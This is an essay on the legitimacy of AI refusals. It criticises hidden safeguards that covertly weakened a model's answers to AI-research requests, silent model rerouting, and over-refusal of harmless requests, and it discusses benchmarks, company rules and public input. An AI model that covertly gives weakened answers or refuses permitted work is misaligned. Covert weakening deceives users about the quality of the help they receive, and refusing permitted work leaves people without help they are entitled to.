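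Anthropic tried safeguards in Fable 5 that made its help less effective, without telling the user, when it detected requests about building the most advanced AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that a paragraph in a 319-page document revealed the practice. Anthropic estimated that it affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, but people who worked on AI could not tell which answers were affected, so they had reason to doubt all of them.

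Researchers and former employees protested, and the day after the release Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the hidden safeguards visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reprints the company's explanation that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them, whereas hidden ones had let it launch quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic promised to show users every switch to a weaker model and to give programmers a reason for each refusal.

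Fable 5 already told users when it restricted answers about biology and hacking, the subjects where Anthropic had the most to say about catastrophic misuse, so it is hard to argue that safety required hiding its restrictions on AI research. A developer can usually tell users that an answer was restricted, what general subject the restriction covers, and how to apply for wider access, while keeping the exact boundary and the dangerous details secret.

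Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of use. The same restriction can reduce a danger and hold back competitors. In the delegation model, the commercial interest is a possible source of bias, and users who do not know about a restriction cannot ask how much that interest influenced it.

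### The dispute over rerouted conversations

In 2025, many ChatGPT users objected to a measure meant to protect them. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In September, the company began testing a system that passed messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. Many users who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, for its warmth noticed that its replies had changed. They complained that OpenAI had switched models without telling them and was treating paying adults like children.

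Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the model if a user asked. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems, and he promised to relax the restrictions.

Telling users about the switch would not have helped anyone build a weapon. OpenAI could have worried that a notice would upset someone in distress, but showing the model's name beside each reply would have informed users without labelling them. Giving the name on request helps only people who already suspect a switch.

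### Measuring mistaken refusals

Published figures do not show how often today's chatbots refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. Anthropic reports the 85 per cent reduction but not the share of harmless questions that its classifier still blocks.

In *OR-Bench* (2025), Cui and colleagues tested models with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. This trade-off does not seem to be fixed, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra improved on its predecessors in both respects. But OpenAI ran these safety tests without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the public version, so the tests did not count harmless requests that a classifier would block. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model itself rarely refused harmless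 requests on sensitive topics in tests, but that the company expects its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to judge chatbot responses. Responses that gave general information but left out usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Users' actual motives made almost no difference to how they felt. The engineer might therefore mind less if the chatbot explained in general terms how such attacks work. Like the experiments described earlier, this study measures acceptance, not legitimacy.

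### What the companies' own rules require

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how each company's models should behave, both warn against paternalism. When a person asks for help with something legal that endangers only herself, Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy, and generally to favour autonomy. It also tells Claude not to lecture people or assume bad intentions on little evidence.

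OpenAI approaches the problem by deciding who may change each rule. To avoid being paternalistic, the April 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) makes as many instructions as possible into guidelines that users can override implicitly. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Users must explicitly ask to change the defaults one level up, and they cannot change the rules above those, which OpenAI or an app's developer sets. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes made in August 2026, including clearer principles for relationships between AI and teenagers and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

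Neither company promises users a full explanation. Askell and colleagues want Claude to tell people what it will not help with, so that they can look elsewhere, but do not require it to give a reason. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's rule at the time that a refusal should typically be one sentence, with a brief apology and a statement that the model could not help. OpenAI also forbade its models to preach. A short refusal avoids insulting people, but it leaves them without a reason they could contest.

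The constitution also includes a rule that Claude should not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best work, because that would be dishonest. Fable 5's hidden safeguards had much the same effect on users. It would be a poor defence for Anthropic to reply that the rule covers only Claude's own choices and that the company imposed the weakening from outside. Rules for the model would then not protect users from the safeguards around it.

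Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Claude's constitution is written primarily for Claude. Anthropic explains its reasons in the document because it thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values. Anyone can read it, but a user who has just received a refusal would have to work out which of its 84 pages applied.

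Models also break their makers' rules. Ahmed and colleagues generated test requests for each rule and had AI models judge the answers. When a model from the same company judged the answers against that company's rules, Anthropic's model complied about 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. The requests were deliberately difficult and the models are now old, so the figures do not describe ordinary use today.

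A model can also fail such a test by doing the right thing. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR.

### Whether a refusal coerces anyone

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether developers coerce users by deciding what a model will refuse. They think coercion is a more pressing worry than authority. A car that cannot exceed a certain speed forces its driver to slow down rather than ordering her to, so the question is whether anyone may use that power over her.

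They argue that any coercion comes from the person or organisation that sets the rules, and that the AI is only the means. They compare this to an abusive partner controlling what someone can do with her bank account, where nobody would blame the account itself.

Whether the rules coerce users depends on what alternatives they have. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce its user as long as she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, just as a vegan supermarket does not coerce its customers. If everyone had to shop through that one assistant, its refusal would coerce her.

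Some people want the public to set the rules for AI, instead of leaving them to experts. To defend this as a way of preventing illegitimate coercion, Steingrüber and Baum say, they must establish four claims:

1. A developer can coerce users through the rules it gives an AI.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Rules chosen by experts could not avoid the problem.

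The first claim is false wherever users can easily leave. The second relies on deep uncertainty about what is right, because a developer that could prove its rules correct would need no vote. But people that uncertain may also struggle to insist that coercion is wrong. In their defense, Steingrüber and Baum argue that people can be surer of some moral claims than of others.

A democratic procedure also needs its own justification, since somebody has to decide who votes and how. If the procedure adopts only what everyone accepts, it may produce too few rules to regulate an AI. As for the fourth claim, experts could prevent coercion by keeping several AIs with different rules available at all times. They might also justify their choices with a method for acting under moral uncertainty, such as giving each moral view a weight and choosing the action that does best overall. Steingrüber and Baum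 conclude that combining expert judgment, public participation and safeguards against monopoly may work best.

To switch providers because of a refusal, users must also know that they have been refused. An AI researcher who received a weakened answer from Fable 5 in June 2026 might have had a better alternative but no reason to look for it. Secrecy can therefore make a refusal coercive even in a competitive market.

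### Hazards that every provider blocks

If every provider refuses detailed help with modifying dangerous viruses, a vaccine researcher cannot get that help from any AI, even though each company has withheld only its own. Keeping a variety of AIs available would not be a safe remedy, because an attacker would need only one permissive provider. Under Steingrüber and Baum's test, the combined refusals would be coercion if the researcher could not do the work without AI, or could do it only with great difficulty. The test does not establish which company is responsible.

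Anthropic defends its biology safeguards by arguing that Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they could not find elsewhere. If so, honest researchers cannot find them elsewhere either. A refusal prevents little harm if another AI would readily give the same help, so the refusals that protect people most are likely to leave honest researchers with the fewest alternatives.

Vetting can give researchers an alternative without giving one to attackers, but the restriction is then only as fair as the vetting. When Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, an equally careful researcher in Kenya could not use it, for a reason unrelated to her conduct.

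The second of the four claims, the democratic argument, is much weaker for the ban on helping to build weapons than for the safety margin around it, which also turns away people with legitimate requests. Almost everyone agrees that preventing mass murder can justify a restriction, and the harm principle supports it, so a developer does not need a vote before refusing to help build a biological weapon. There is far less agreement about how many students and doctors it may turn away to stop one attacker. Expertise in biology can help estimate the numbers, but it cannot settle how to weigh the people turned away against the attacks prevented.

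### Public input to the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and trained a model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and performed about as well on language and mathematics tests. On contentious topics, the model trained on the public's rules tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing.

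The experiment shows that a developer can train a usable model on rules from the public, but it does much less to justify coercion. The participants were all American, and the organisers excluded proposals that they considered unsuitable or that divided the participants. Hard questions about refusals are likely to be divisive. Anthropic also remained free to ignore the result.

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries and compared their views with its Model Spec. It found that their views broadly agreed with the Spec, and it changed some of the Spec's wording where they differed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the goal as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". The company decided which suggestions to adopt, so participants could give their views but had no power over the outcome.

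It would be more useful to ask the public how wide the safety margin should be. In an invented example, a wide margin blocks 100,000 harmless biology questions a month and lets through 10 dangerous ones, while a narrow margin blocks 15,000 and lets through 12. The wide margin therefore blocks 42,500 more harmless questions for each additional dangerous one it stops. Experts would have to estimate the real figures and explain what a dangerous answer could lead to. A citizens' panel could then decide whether the protection is worth that many refusals, and review the decision when the figures change.

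Some of the evidence would have to stay secret. A panel could examine it in private under a duty of confidentiality, as juries do in some trials, and publish its decision and as much of its reasoning as was safe. The vaccine researcher still would not see the full basis for the refusal she received, but people with no stake in the company's profits would have examined it. The panel's decision would only be advice unless the developer committed to following it.
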